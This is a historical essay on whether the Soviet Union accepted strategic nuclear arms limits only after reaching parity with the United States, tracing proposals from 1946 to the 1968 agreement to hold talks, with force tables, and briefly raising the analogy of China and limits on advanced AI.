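# Parity as a Soviet condition for strategic arms limits, and whether AI restraint must wait for it too

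## What was being limited, and what parity can mean

Strategic arms control is the attempt by the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to cap the long-range nuclear weapons that each could use against the other's homeland. In January 1964, according to Russian Life's *SALT I Treaty* (2007), American diplomats in Geneva proposed exploring a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of both sides' strategic weapons. The Soviet government refused. A freeze holds each side at its present level, so it would have preserved an American lead of six to one. *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, by Norris, Arkin and Cochran, lists 1,812 American missile launchers and bombers and 302 Soviet ones at the end of 1963. In May 1972, when the two countries' combined totals of launchers and bombers were about a dozen apart, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a freeze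 on missile launchers with President Richard Nixon.

In 1972 the Soviet Union was ahead, level or far behind in strategic forces, depending on what one counted. The obvious reading of its decision, that it would accept limits only once it had caught up, therefore means little without a measure, and timing alone does not show that catching up was the cause. That reading treats parity, meaning rough equality of strategic forces, as a condition that the trailing state sets before it will bargain. An argument made in 2026 applies the same idea to AI, holding that China will accept limits on advanced AI only once it has drawn level with the United States.

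### The weapons

Negotiators counted strategic delivery vehicles, meaning long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers that can carry nuclear weapons from one superpower's territory or submarines to the other's homeland. There are three kinds. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is based on land, usually in a silo, which is a hardened underground shaft. It arrives within about half an hour, but the enemy knows where the silo is. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) has a launcher that is hard to find, but in the 1970s it was somewhat less accurate than an ICBM. A heavy bomber takes hours and has to get past air defences, but it can carry a large mixed load. One version of the American B-52 could take off with four bombs and twenty short-range missiles.

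For missiles, the unit to count was the launcher (the silo or submarine tube). *Measures and Trends U.S. and U.S.S.R. Strategic Force Effectiveness* (1978), a Santa Fe Corporation study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, gives two reasons. A country may own spare missiles, but reloading a silo takes so long that the number of launchers limits how many missiles it can fire at the outset. Silos are also harder to conceal than missiles.

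By this measure, a launcher with one warhead and a launcher with ten both count as one. That began to matter in 1970, when the United States deployed the first MIRVs, which are multiple warheads carried on one missile and aimed at separate targets. After the rocket burns out, a small vehicle called a bus releases the warheads one at a time, each on its own course, though all the targets have to lie within a limited area. The Minuteman III land missile carried three warheads and the Poseidon submarine missile about ten. The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVs about five years later.

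How many warheads a missile can carry depends largely on its throw-weight, the weight it can deliver, including warheads, decoys and the bus. Throw-weight also partly indicates how many warheads a side could deploy later, because a heavy missile with one big warhead can have a successor with several smaller ones. According to the OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, the Pentagon's own history of the later talks, Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, warned him that the Soviet lead in throw-weight would become a real threat to the Minuteman force as the Soviet MIRV programme went ahead.

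The threat Kissinger meant was a first strike, a surprise attack that destroys the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. Its opposite, assured retaliation, is the ability to absorb such an attack and still do unacceptable damage in reply. American officials put numbers on "unacceptable". In January 1965 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought it reasonable to assume that an aggressor that lost a quarter to a third of its population and about two-thirds of its industry would cease to be a major power for many years. A later defence secretary, James Schlesinger (1974), stated in *Strategic Forces*, a report to Congress, that the United States could still do roughly this much damage after a more devastating attack than the Soviet Union could deliver.

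MIRVs could let an attacker destroy more missiles in a first strike than it used. Suppose it aims two warheads at every silo. With single-warhead missiles, it uses 200 missiles to destroy 100, which leaves it worse off than before. With six warheads on each missile, it uses 34. This calculation assumes that every warhead works and lands close enough to break open a silo, which was far from true of Soviet missiles in 1972, but it explains why planners on both sides watched accuracy and throw-weight so closely.

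Anti-ballistic missiles (ABM) defend against incoming missiles, but they were a worry when combined with a first strike. A defence too thin to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles the other side had left after a first strike, so retaliation would no longer be assured. A 1971 statement in the Congressional Record listed a Soviet ABM system first among three threats to the American deterrent, alongside missile attacks on silos and on bombers, though its author thought the United States had already over-reacted to all three. Defences also made warhead numbers more important, since one way to beat an ABM system is to send more warheads than it can handle.

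### Two forces built differently

The United States spread its weapons across all three kinds of delivery vehicle, so that if one failed the others could still retaliate. It kept about half its missile submarines at sea and a large fraction of its bombers on alert. The Soviet Union put most of its effort into land-based missiles. In *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance* (1976), the CIA estimated that no more than 15 percent of Soviet missile submarines were normally on patrol, and it believed Soviet planners expected enough warning of war to get ready.

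Some of this goes back to an earlier Soviet preference for shorter-range weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) describes Soviet planners of the early missile age as continental in outlook, with only "skimpy" intercontinental forces. It cites Schlesinger's guess that the German invasion of 1941 had fixed their attention on an attack from Western Europe. The Soviet build-up came in the second half of the 1960s, and most of it went into ICBMs.

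National character explains less of the difference in missile size than people later assumed. Until 1966 the American Titan II could deliver roughly twice the explosive yield of any Soviet ICBM. The United States then chose to expand its force with the Minuteman, which was smaller, cheaper and more accurate, while the Soviet Union deployed many of a very large missile, the SS-9. The CIA admitted that it did not know why. Soviet designers might have wanted to make up for poor accuracy, offset the Titan II, or gain some ability to destroy American silos.

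Geography added another difference. The United States had allies across oceans, and to defend them it kept nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe, in Asia and on carriers. These forward-based systems could reach the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union's allies were its neighbours, so bases on their territory did not put Soviet forces any closer to the United States.

The table gives Norris and colleagues' figures for the end of 1971, five months before Nixon and Brezhnev signed.

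| End of 1971 | United States | Soviet Union | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strategic delivery vehicles | 2,087 | 2,075 | Level |
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,511 | Soviet Union, by 43% |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 407 | United States, by 61% |
| Bombers | 377 | 157 | United States, 2.4 to 1 |
| Warheads and bombs | 6,064 | 2,615 | United States, 2.3 to 1 |

The launcher figures are fairly reliable. The last row is less certain, because nearly half the American total is weapons on bombers, and nobody outside the war-planning staff knew how many each aircraft would carry. The Pentagon's published count for November 1971 was lower for both sides, at 4,700 for the United States and 2,100 for the Soviet Union, but the ratio was almost the same. Without bombers, the American lead shrinks to about 1.6 to 1.

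The table omits throw-weight, in which the Soviet Union led. The Santa Fe study dates the Soviet lead in ICBM throw-weight to 1967, well before any lead in launchers. These differences gave Americans plenty to argue about. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* quotes the Harvard professor Paul Doty's observation that hawks emphasized throw-weight, while doves focused on warheads.

The date of parity likewise depends on what is counted. The Soviet Union pulled ahead in land-based missiles in 1969 by the Santa Fe study's reckoning and in 1970 by the CIA's. It pulled ahead in total delivery vehicles during 1972. It still trailed in warheads in 1987, when Norris and colleagues' tables end, and the American lead was growing in the early 1970s as the United States fitted MIRVs. Anyone who claims that the Soviet Union signed because it had reached parity must mean parity in launchers,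 or parity in some looser sense than equal numbers.

### What each standard lets its user count

In a looser sense, parity means assured retaliation. The OSD Historical Office defines strategic parity as each side's ability to survive a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage. Under this definition, the only weapons that matter are those that would survive a first strike and reach their targets, and beyond a certain point a larger arsenal adds nothing. The definition also implies that the Soviet Union reached parity early. Schlesinger judged that by 1966–67 it had "a very substantial intercontinental counter-deterrent", though at the end of 1966 it had 570 delivery vehicles to America's 2,139. A state can therefore be at parity in this sense with about a quarter of its rival's delivery vehicles, which matters for any theory about when a trailing state will negotiate.

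Nixon's first standard was close to this. *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency*, part of a report on foreign policy, defined sufficiency in its narrow military sense as enough force to inflict damage that would deter an attacker. It added that the concept was partly political, so the standard never depended only on how many warheads would survive an attack.

Essential equivalence, the American standard of the 1970s, is more demanding. It requires forces to be equal overall, though they may differ in their parts. Schlesinger also wanted the Soviet Union and "third audiences" to perceive them as equivalent, which makes appearances part of the test. Under this standard, one can count launchers, warheads, accuracy and throw-weight, and offset a deficit in one with a lead in another. But it gives no rule for converting between them, such as how many submarine warheads make up for one SS-9.

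Schlesinger judged parity largely by throw-weight. As defence secretary, he told Congress in March 1974 that Soviet ICBM throw-weight could rise from 6–7 million pounds to 10–12 million. With MIRVs and better accuracy, that might support some 7,000 large warheads on land-based missiles alone. Inside the government he argued that equal numbers of launchers or warheads would not be enough without roughly equal throw-weight. Kissinger and the National Security Council staff preferred measures they thought they could negotiate, such as the numbers of launchers and MIRVed missiles.

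The Federation of American Scientists' *Inessential Equivalence, Rigid Response, Firing on Warning, and Waste* (1975) complained that the Pentagon's standard now demanded strict equality in whichever characteristics the United States was behind. The complaint had some merit. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) notes that the United States kept its lead in total warheads and in the survivability of its forces, yet some analysts of the mid-1970s found a Soviet advantage in "residual potential", a measure based on the throw-weight of the remaining launchers. But Schlesinger also had a substantive concern. If heavy, accurate missiles could one day destroy the Minuteman force, a lead in small submarine warheads would not restore it, although the submarines could still retaliate.

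Under the Soviet standard of "equality and equal security", equal numbers were not enough. Limits also had to allow for geography, allies' weapons and American bases near Soviet territory. Soviet planners had to consider Britain, France and China as well as the United States, while China was the only sizeable nuclear power besides the Soviet Union that threatened the United States.

In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in 1969, Soviet negotiators proposed to call "strategic" any American or Soviet weapon able to reach the other side's territory. This definition applied the same test to both countries, but it would have included American aircraft on carriers and in Europe while excluding Soviet intermediate-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, which could not reach the United States. The American side answered that only intercontinental weapons belonged in the talks.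 It argued that its forward-based aircraft were there to offset those Soviet missiles, and that bargaining the aircraft away would damage its commitments to allies, as Russian Life recounts.

Both positions had real grounds. A bomb flown from an airfield in England does the same damage in Minsk as a warhead from North Dakota, and it is hard to see why a Soviet general should have ignored it. But the United States could hardly give up the aircraft and leave the missiles facing its allies untouched. The disagreement also affects the table, because Norris and colleagues' totals leave out carrier aircraft and other weapons that could hit either homeland but fell outside the SALT counts. Adding the American forward-based systems to the 2,087 turns the near-tie at the end of 1971 into an American lead, so by its own standard the Soviet Union had not yet caught up when it signed.

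## Before 1967: limits offered to a state that was behind

States that are behind do sometimes accept arms limits. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, Japan accepted a limit of 315,000 tons on its battleships and battlecruisers, 60 percent of the 525,000 tons that Britain and the United States were each allowed. Japanese naval planners had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, which they thought was the minimum needed to defeat a fleet crossing the Pacific.

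In exchange, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. The nearest American base that could support a battle fleet was then in Hawaii, and the United States also had to guard its Atlantic coast. Sixty percent of the American total could therefore mean superiority in the waters around Japan. The treaty also cut short an American building programme, dating from 1916, that Japan could not match. The navy already took about a third of Japanese government spending, and the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, concluded that an open race would leave Japan with a worse ratio than the one on offer.

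For a decade the treaty worked better for Japan than its terms implied, because Japan built close to its limit and the United States did not. Then, in 1934, Congress authorised construction up to the treaty limits. By that time, officers who had opposed the ratio from the start dominated the Japanese navy. Japan had seized Manchuria and announced its departure from the League of Nations, and many Japanese saw a lower ratio as an insult. In December 1934 the Japanese government gave notice that it would leave the treaty two years later. It demanded a "common upper limit", meaning parity in tonnage, and walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936 when the other powers refused.

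Both decisions fit one calculation. A trailing state compares the balance that a limit would fix with the balance it expects after building, less the cost and the risk of building. It gains by accepting if

F > B − C − R

where F is the value it places on the frozen balance, B the value of the balance it expects after building, C the cost of the weapons and R the risk. The risk includes war, and also the chance that the leading state will respond by building faster. Nobody can measure these values, and a government may judge them badly. But the formula does show that parity is not strictly necessary. A state that expects to fall further behind should take an unequal limit, especially if the other side adds something like a promise about bases. A state that expects to catch up at a bearable price should refuse the same limit.

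### The bomb, fissile material and the plans of 1962

The Soviet Union first faced this choice in 1946, when it had no atomic bombs and the United States had a handful. In June Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority should own or manage all the mines and plants that could contribute to a bomb. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after this system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that a ban and the destruction of all existing bombs come first.

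Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its own bomb project and opened its territory to inspectors while the United States kept its monopoly. If the plan had then collapsed, only the United States would have had bombs. The plan stalled after the Soviet delegate abstained in the commission's vote at the end of 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. According to a history compiled by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Washington withdrew the plan in 1955 after concluding that inspectors could no longer verify that all existing weapons had been eliminated.

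A rough ceiling still seemed possible in 1956, when President Eisenhower proposed that both sides stop producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that make a nuclear explosion. The cutoff would not have reduced existing stocks, and the American stock was much larger. The Soviet Union consistently rejected the idea, arguing that it required excessive control without reducing the nuclear threat. When President Lyndon Johnson renewed the offer in 1964, Soviet negotiators objected that it might disclose the size of their stockpile and endanger their security.

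According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, warned in 1964 that the gap in stocks would narrow after 1965. A cutoff might then no longer benefit the United States, especially if it decided to deploy an ABM system, whose interceptors would need their own warheads. If a cutoff suited Washington only while it preserved a large American lead, the Soviet Union had a good reason to wait.

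In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted plans for general and complete disarmament to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva. The American plan would have cut delivery vehicles and other major arms by equal percentages in each stage, while the Soviet plan would have eliminated all delivery vehicles and foreign bases at the outset. The United States had already been ahead for some time. In *Letter From Gates to Herter*, which commented on an earlier disarmament study, Eisenhower's defence secretary, Thomas Gates, had described American strategic delivery capability as "substantially in excess" of the Soviet Union's.

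The choice between these rules mattered more than the size of any cut. In an invented example, the leading state has 1,000 launchers and the trailing state has 250.

| Rule | Leading state | Trailing state | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 1,000 | 250 | 4 to 1 | 750 |
| Each cuts 30 percent | 700 | 175 | 4 to 1 | 525 |
| Each scraps 100 launchers | 900 | 150 | 6 to 1 | 750 |
| Equal ceiling of 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
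| No limit, each adds 750 | 1,750 | 1,000 | 1.75 to 1 | 750 |

A freeze and an equal percentage cut both keep the ratio at 4 to 1, but the cut may leave the trailing state worse off, even though the leading state scraps 300 launchers and the trailing state only 75. If one launcher in ten would survive a first strike, the trailing state has 25 left to retaliate with under the freeze and 17 or 18 after the cut. That is a loss for a government that cares mainly about assured retaliation, despite the smaller gap in launchers.

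The last row shows why the state that is behind would want to build. Even if the leading state matches every new launcher, the ratio falls below 2 to 1. To keep it at 4 to 1, the leading state would have to build four launchers for every one the other state builds.

The Soviet plan of March 1962 was in effect an equal ceiling of zero. Gromyko, by now foreign minister, softened it that September to let each superpower keep some ICBMs and defensive missiles through the first two of the plan's three stages. In 1963 he extended this "nuclear umbrella" to the end of the third. Soviet negotiators would not give a number until Washington accepted the principle, but the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency inferred that it might be fewer than 100 for each side. At a ceiling of 100, the leading state in the illustration would scrap 90 percent of its launchers and the trailing state 60 percent.

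The United States rejected the plan because it would have ended American nuclear superiority and closed American bases abroad early on. The United States and its allies also feared that once nuclear delivery vehicles were gone, the Soviet Union's stronger conventional forces would dominate Europe. Neither government can have expected the other to accept its plan, and the proposals were partly propaganda. Still, the Soviet Union was willing to propose very deep limits while it was far behind, though it wanted them to produce equality rather than keep the existing ratio, as Washington preferred.

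### The freeze proposal of 1964

The proposal that Johnson sent to Geneva on 21 January 1964 belonged to the American tradition. *Statement by the President on the Reopening of the Geneva Disarmament Conference* (Johnson, 1964), a public version issued the same day, listed five ideas. The first four concerned the spread of nuclear weapons, observation posts, fissile material and the use of force to change borders. The fifth was that the two sides would "explore freezing the numbers and kinds" of their offensive and defensive strategic vehicles.

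American officials had not yet worked out what this meant, and they filled in the details over the following months. As Wainhouse, Bechhoefer and colleagues (1968), in *Arms Control Agreements*, describe it, the freeze covered five categories:

- land-based missiles with a range of at least 5,000 kilometres, and sea-based missiles with a range of at least 100;
- heavy bombers, with an empty weight of 40,000 kilograms or more;
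- land-based missiles with a range of 1,000 to 5,000 kilometres;
- medium bombers, with an empty weight of 25,000 to 40,000 kilograms;
- ABM systems.

Neither side could make new types of weapon in these categories or increase the number of existing ones. Each could replace missiles lost, worn out or fired in training, one for one with the same type, up to a yearly quota. They could test-fire missiles to check that existing ones worked, but not to develop new ones. The rules also covered building and improving launchers.

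The ban on new types mattered almost as much as the limit on numbers. The Soviet Union was then testing the very large SS-9, and the freeze would have stopped it. The United States would have given something up too. In December 1963 the budget director, Kermit Gordon, discussed a plan to replace the first 800 Minuteman missiles with an improved model in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, and a strict ban might have blocked that plan. But the same memorandum recommended a military budget that, for the first time, contained no further build-up in strategic forces. The American side expected a freeze to take three or four years to negotiate, so it would probably have come into force after the United States had built most of what it wanted. The Soviet Union could also have kept building during that time, though it had much further to go.

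A freeze at the end-of-1963 totals, 1,812 American to 302 Soviet, would have fixed the ratio at six to one. The proposal also covered medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union had many of these aimed at Western Europe, so a freeze would have preserved its lead in them, but that lead was of little use to a government that wanted to be able to strike the United States.

Soviet negotiators first attacked the proposal for leaving room for the multilateral force (MLF), a planned NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews. Moscow feared that the MLF would give West Germany a share in nuclear weapons. The objection was fair, since the proposal was called a freeze and American officials had agreed among themselves to protect the MLF, which they thought might well exist before any agreement took effect. Soviet negotiators also asked why the proposal left out shorter-range tactical missiles.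 On 28 July, a British minister told Parliament that there had been no progress "because the Russians still will not accept the proposal" (Hansard, 1964). After the American delegation presented its full inspection scheme in August, Soviet negotiators called the inspection excessive.

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought these objections had a more basic cause. It concluded that the Soviet Union "was not willing to accept measures which preserved U.S. nuclear superiority". The agency had sponsored the freeze proposal and had good reason to want it to succeed, which makes its conclusion more credible. But this is still an American inference about Soviet motives, without Soviet documents to support it.

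One CIA analyst had expected more Soviet interest in limits. Halpern (1964), in *The Soviet Strategic Interest in Limited Disarmament*, a working paper dated 6 March, argued that inferiority gave the Soviet Union a motive to seek limits, which might at least stop the gap from widening. Even symmetrical cuts would deprive the United States of an important advantage, its greater capacity to build weapons. The Soviet economy was under strain, and in Halpern's view the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had "clearly rejected" a radical increase in the production of strategic weapons. In the formula's terms, Halpern thought limits were attractive because building would cost the Soviet Union a great deal and gain it little.

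The reasoning was sound, but its premise about Soviet production soon proved wrong. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964) reports that on 12 September a senior American official told the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, of increasing worry about the appearance of more single silos, tests of new and larger missiles, steady improvement in nuclear submarines, and radar work that might mean an ABM system. The great Soviet build-up came after 1965, under Khrushchev's successors. By the end of 1966 the American total was 2,139 and the Soviet total was 570. The gap had grown slightly, from 1,510 to 1,569, but the ratio had fallen from six to one to less than four to one. Within three years of refusing the freeze, the Soviet Union had a better ratio than the freeze would have given it.

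This does not prove that Soviet leaders made the calculation in 1964. Halpern also saw signs that military leaders disagreed with Khrushchev about arms limits, and suggested that negative Soviet behaviour in Geneva might partly reflect indecision in Moscow. But the refusal continued after Khrushchev lost power in October 1964. According to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Wants A Halt To Arms Race*, American officials told reporters in December 1966 that the proposed freeze, now extended to all nuclear weapons, had still met with no favourable response.

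### What Moscow signed in 1963

Khrushchev had nonetheless reached agreements with the United States only months before Johnson's proposal. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater but allowed them underground. In October both governments supported a United Nations resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit.

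The Soviet Union was about as far behind in 1963 as in 1964, so inferiority alone did not keep it from signing. None of these agreements fixed the ratio of forces. The hotline reduced the risk of war by accident or miscalculation, which both countries had just faced in the Cuban missile crisis, without weakening the Soviet Union's position in the competition. The test ban left both sides free to build as many missiles as they liked and to keep developing warheads through underground tests. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Sixty-Second Meeting* (1964), India's delegate said that the three agreements "are not on disarmament measures" but welcomed them as steps towards disarmament.

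The test ban may even have suited the Soviet Union, though it was the trailing state. It had already exploded very high-yield bombs in the atmosphere, and when American officials considered a ban on larger underground tests in 1965, the Joint Chiefs objected that the Soviet Union was ahead in large weapons. Halpern listed two further Soviet interests in limits generally. They could slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and they could steer competition into fields that suited the Soviet Union better than a race in numbers. The test ban did little to slow the spread where Moscow most needed it to, because China refused to sign and tested its first bomb in October 1964.

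In April 1964, Johnson, Khrushchev and the British prime minister also announced parallel cuts in the production of fissile material, without a treaty or a common ratio. As part of the Soviet cuts, Khrushchev promised to stop building two large plutonium reactors, but the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency doubted that Moscow kept this promise.

### Inspection as a rival explanation

None of these agreements required foreign inspectors on Soviet territory, whereas the Baruch Plan, the cutoff and the freeze all did. The record therefore supports another explanation, that Soviet leaders objected to inspection and would have refused those three proposals whatever the strategic balance.

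The best evidence for it comes from the negotiations on a comprehensive test ban, which would have covered underground tests too. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and Britain insisted on visits to suspicious sites. After the Cuban crisis Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, and the Western governments asked for seven. Neither side gave way, and Khrushchev withdrew his offer when the final talks began. The three governments settled for a ban on tests in the environments where they could detect them from outside. A dispute over inspection thus prevented a comprehensive ban that, like the limited treaty, would not have frozen the American lead in launchers.

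Inspection of the freeze would have gone much further. Inspectors would have lived at the plants still making replacement missiles, watched space launches and made unannounced visits to factories that had stopped weapons work. They would not have counted existing stocks, which had been an obstacle in earlier talks. Wainhouse and colleagues sketched a hypothetical inspectorate for a country with 100 declared plants, with 751 people if the plants worked one shift a day and 1,231 if they worked three. All of them would have come from the rival side. The Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, hinted privately that something might be possible if the United States dropped its inspection demands, but he made no counterproposal.

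Secrecy mattered more to the Soviet Union because it was behind. Halpern counted secrecy among the main Soviet advantages in a competition for which the country lacked the resources, and described how Khrushchev had used false claims about missile strength to demand concessions from the West. American officials had publicly exposed the bluff in September 1961, so by 1964 the Soviet Union had less left to protect. But hiding the exact size and position of a missile force also helps a small force more than a large one, since an attacker that knows both may be able to destroy nearly all of it. Inspection therefore made a frozen balance even less attractive to the weaker side, so the two explanations overlap.

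The two can be separated in the Soviet "nuclear umbrella" plan. Moscow was willing to let inspectors visit the launch sites of the missiles that each side declared, a partial departure from its earlier position. It still offered no way to find hidden missiles, and Washington never tested the offer. But the plan suggests that Soviet leaders would tolerate more inspection if equality came with it. A source note in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* quotes Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, describing the traditional policy on 2 March 1964 as "no inspection without actual disarmament". A freeze did not meet that condition, because it required inspection without disarming either side.

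Offering the freeze without inspectors would have been a better test of whether Moscow objected to the ratio itself. Khrushchev had pointed out in 1963 that each side could now photograph the other by satellite, and the arms control agency was more willing than the CIA or the Defense Department to rely on satellites for verification. After Khrushchev's fall, the agency drafted a proposal for a two-year halt to building new land-based ICBM and ABM sites, which each government would verify with its own satellites and other intelligence. The administration did not approve it at the time. The refusals of 1964 therefore do not show whether Moscow would have accepted a six-to-one ratio without inspections of its factories. Its signature in 1972 does not settle the question either, because by then satellites had replaced inspectors and the two totals were nearly equal.

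## 1967–1969: why Moscow agreed to talk

The Soviet position began to soften in December 1966, when the United States still had nearly four times as many strategic delivery vehicles as the Soviet Union. A month earlier, McNamara had announced that the Soviet Union was starting to deploy an ABM system and that the United States might build one too. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Dobrynin indicated in December that Moscow was interested in an understanding on both offensive and defensive weapons. The Soviet government took another eighteen months to agree to formal talks, which did not open until November 1969.

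### From a first hint to Helsinki

Johnson followed up in January 1967 with a letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. He warned that a Soviet ABM system would pressure the United States to deploy its own and add offensive weapons. The Soviet Union would probably respond by building more, and neither country would be much safer. He proposed talks on "a mutually acceptable and stable balance of forces". Each side would verify this balance as far as possible by its own means, which in practice meant satellites instead of inspectors.

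Kosygin replied at the end of February that he was ready to exchange views. But Gromyko gave the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, a statement accusing the United States of using "stability" as an excuse to preserve the existing strategic situation. Gromyko wanted "equally to ensure the security of each side" by cutting offensive weapons to strictly limited numbers. This proposal sounded much like his nuclear umbrella plan.

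In March Thompson assured him that limits should not "freeze an advantage to one or the other side", and proposed starting talks in Moscow on 12 April. Officials in Washington were not united on this. Nine days earlier, Adrian Fisher of the arms control agency had pointed out to colleagues that a freeze would leave the United States with a clear lead in ICBMs, and General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had argued for keeping American superiority. The Soviet government never answered Thompson's message.

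Johnson tried again in person when he met Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 and 25 June 1967. Over lunch on the first day, McNamara explained to Kosygin why he thought missile defences were destabilising. A photo caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021) describes "a bemused Kosygin". *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, the fullest summary, reports that Kosygin said he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had described offensive weapons as cheaper than defensive ones, and that he thought the real cause of tension was the growth of offensive weapons "beyond reason".

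McNamara's colleagues thought Kosygin had misunderstood the argument, but he had a point, because a ban on defences alone would have left the American lead in missiles untouched. He told British ministers, in a conversation published by the National Security Archive, that scrapping ABM plans would just free money for offensive weapons. At Glassboro, McNamara and Johnson both insisted that they wanted to limit offensive and defensive weapons together. On the second day, Kosygin still objected that the American proposals seemed to cover only defensive systems, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

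Johnson kept asking when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives, but Kosygin went home without naming a date. Kosygin had offered to return with a delegation of experts if Johnson really wanted to discuss disarmament. However, he saw no real possibilities while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled after that month's Arab-Israeli war.

In September McNamara announced a light ABM system, Sentinel, meant mainly to stop a small Chinese attack. Johnson wrote to Kosygin again in January 1968 and got no immediate response. In May he proposed that the two governments announce talks during the United Nations debate on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. This time the answer was favourable. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Kosygin wrote on 21 June that he hoped to exchange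 views more concretely "before long", Johnson suggested announcing the talks on 1 July, and Kosygin agreed on 27 June. Johnson made the announcement as the treaty opened for signature.

The Soviet government proposed to begin the talks in Geneva on 30 September 1968. On 20 August, on the eve of a public announcement of the talks and a summit, Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia. Johnson still hoped for a summit that autumn, but the Soviet side lost interest in dealing with him after Nixon won the presidential election. When Soviet diplomats raised the talks with Nixon's advisers around the time he took office in January 1969, the advisers said that political and strategic issues could not be completely separated. Negotiators first met in Helsinki that November. The Soviet Union had agreed to talk sixteen months earlier, so the strategic balance in June 1968 matters more for explaining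 its decision than the balance when the talks opened.

### How far behind the Soviet Union was

The table's estimates for even years come from Morriss (1990), in *Russia, the Soviet Union and Arms Control 1899-1987*, and those for mid-1967 come from the State Department's *A Study of US-Soviet Military Relationships 1957-1976* (1967). The American figure comes first in each pair.

| Year | ICBM launchers | Submarine launchers | All delivery vehicles | Warheads and bombs |
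|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 800 / 200 | 336 / 20 | 2,416 / 375 | 6,800 / 500 |
| 1966 | 1,054 / 250 | 592 / 30 | 2,396 / 435 | 5,000 / 550 |
| Mid-1967 | 1,054 / about 550 | 656 / about 105 | 2,450 / about 860 | 4,179 / about 890 |
| 1968 | 1,054 / 850 | 656 / 40 | 2,360 / 1,045 | 4,500 / 850 |
| 1970 | 1,054 / 1,300 | 656 / 240 | 2,230 / 1,680 | 3,900 / 1,800 |

The two sources probably treat older submarines and bombers differently, which would explain why the Soviet submarine force seems to shrink in 1968. Neither matches Norris and colleagues exactly, but the trend is clear enough. The United States stopped adding ICBM launchers after 1966, while the Soviet Union increased its own fivefold in four years.

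When the Soviet Union agreed to talk in 1968, it had 81 percent as many ICBM launchers as the United States, 44 percent as many delivery vehicles and 19 percent as many warheads. But its planners could see that it was catching up in launchers and delivery vehicles. Between 1966 and 1968 the gap in ICBM launchers shrank by about 300 a year, and at that rate the remaining 204 would disappear in less than a year. The gap in all delivery vehicles shrank by about 320 a year, to 1,315. A planner who extended that trend in 1968 would have predicted equality in 1972, which was close to what happened. Norris and colleagues' totals were almost level at the end of 1971, while Morriss puts the Soviet Union ahead in 1973.

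State Department analysts expected MIRVs to raise the American warhead total from about 4,000 in 1967 to 8,000 in 1976, with the increase starting in 1970. For 1972 they forecast 6,000 American warheads against 2,000 Soviet ones. A Soviet planner with a similar forecast would have expected to catch up in launchers just as the United States widened its lead in warheads.

Schlesinger's judgement that the Soviet Union had a substantial deterrent by 1966–67 fits the evidence of the time. In 1962 its ICBMs stood unprotected at only 20 separate aiming points. The new missiles went into hardened silos, spaced so that one warhead could not destroy several. The Joint Chiefs' estimate of how many Americans would die even if the United States struck first rose from 28 million for January 1965 to 76 million for January 1966 and 82 million for January 1967. These are American estimates, and Soviet planners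 may have had less faith in their own missiles. Still, if assured retaliation had been the Soviet condition for talking, Moscow could have accepted the offer of March 1967.

Parity in ICBM launchers fits the timing better, if the prospect of parity was enough for Moscow. Moscow also gave up nothing by agreeing to talk, since it had not promised to stop building. By Morriss's figures, it added about 450 ICBM launchers between 1968 and 1970.

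### The case for parity

Gromyko's February 1967 statement is the best Soviet evidence that inequality was the obstacle. By then Washington was no longer demanding inspectors, and he objected to the balance that a "stable" arrangement would preserve.

American analysts drew the same conclusion from the build-up. In December 1967 the State Department group judged that Soviet leaders "would hardly wish to freeze" their forces while they were gaining ground, and that Moscow probably thought the chances of a major agreement were quite poor. The group proved too pessimistic about talks, which Kosygin accepted six months later, but the Soviet Union kept building, as it had expected.

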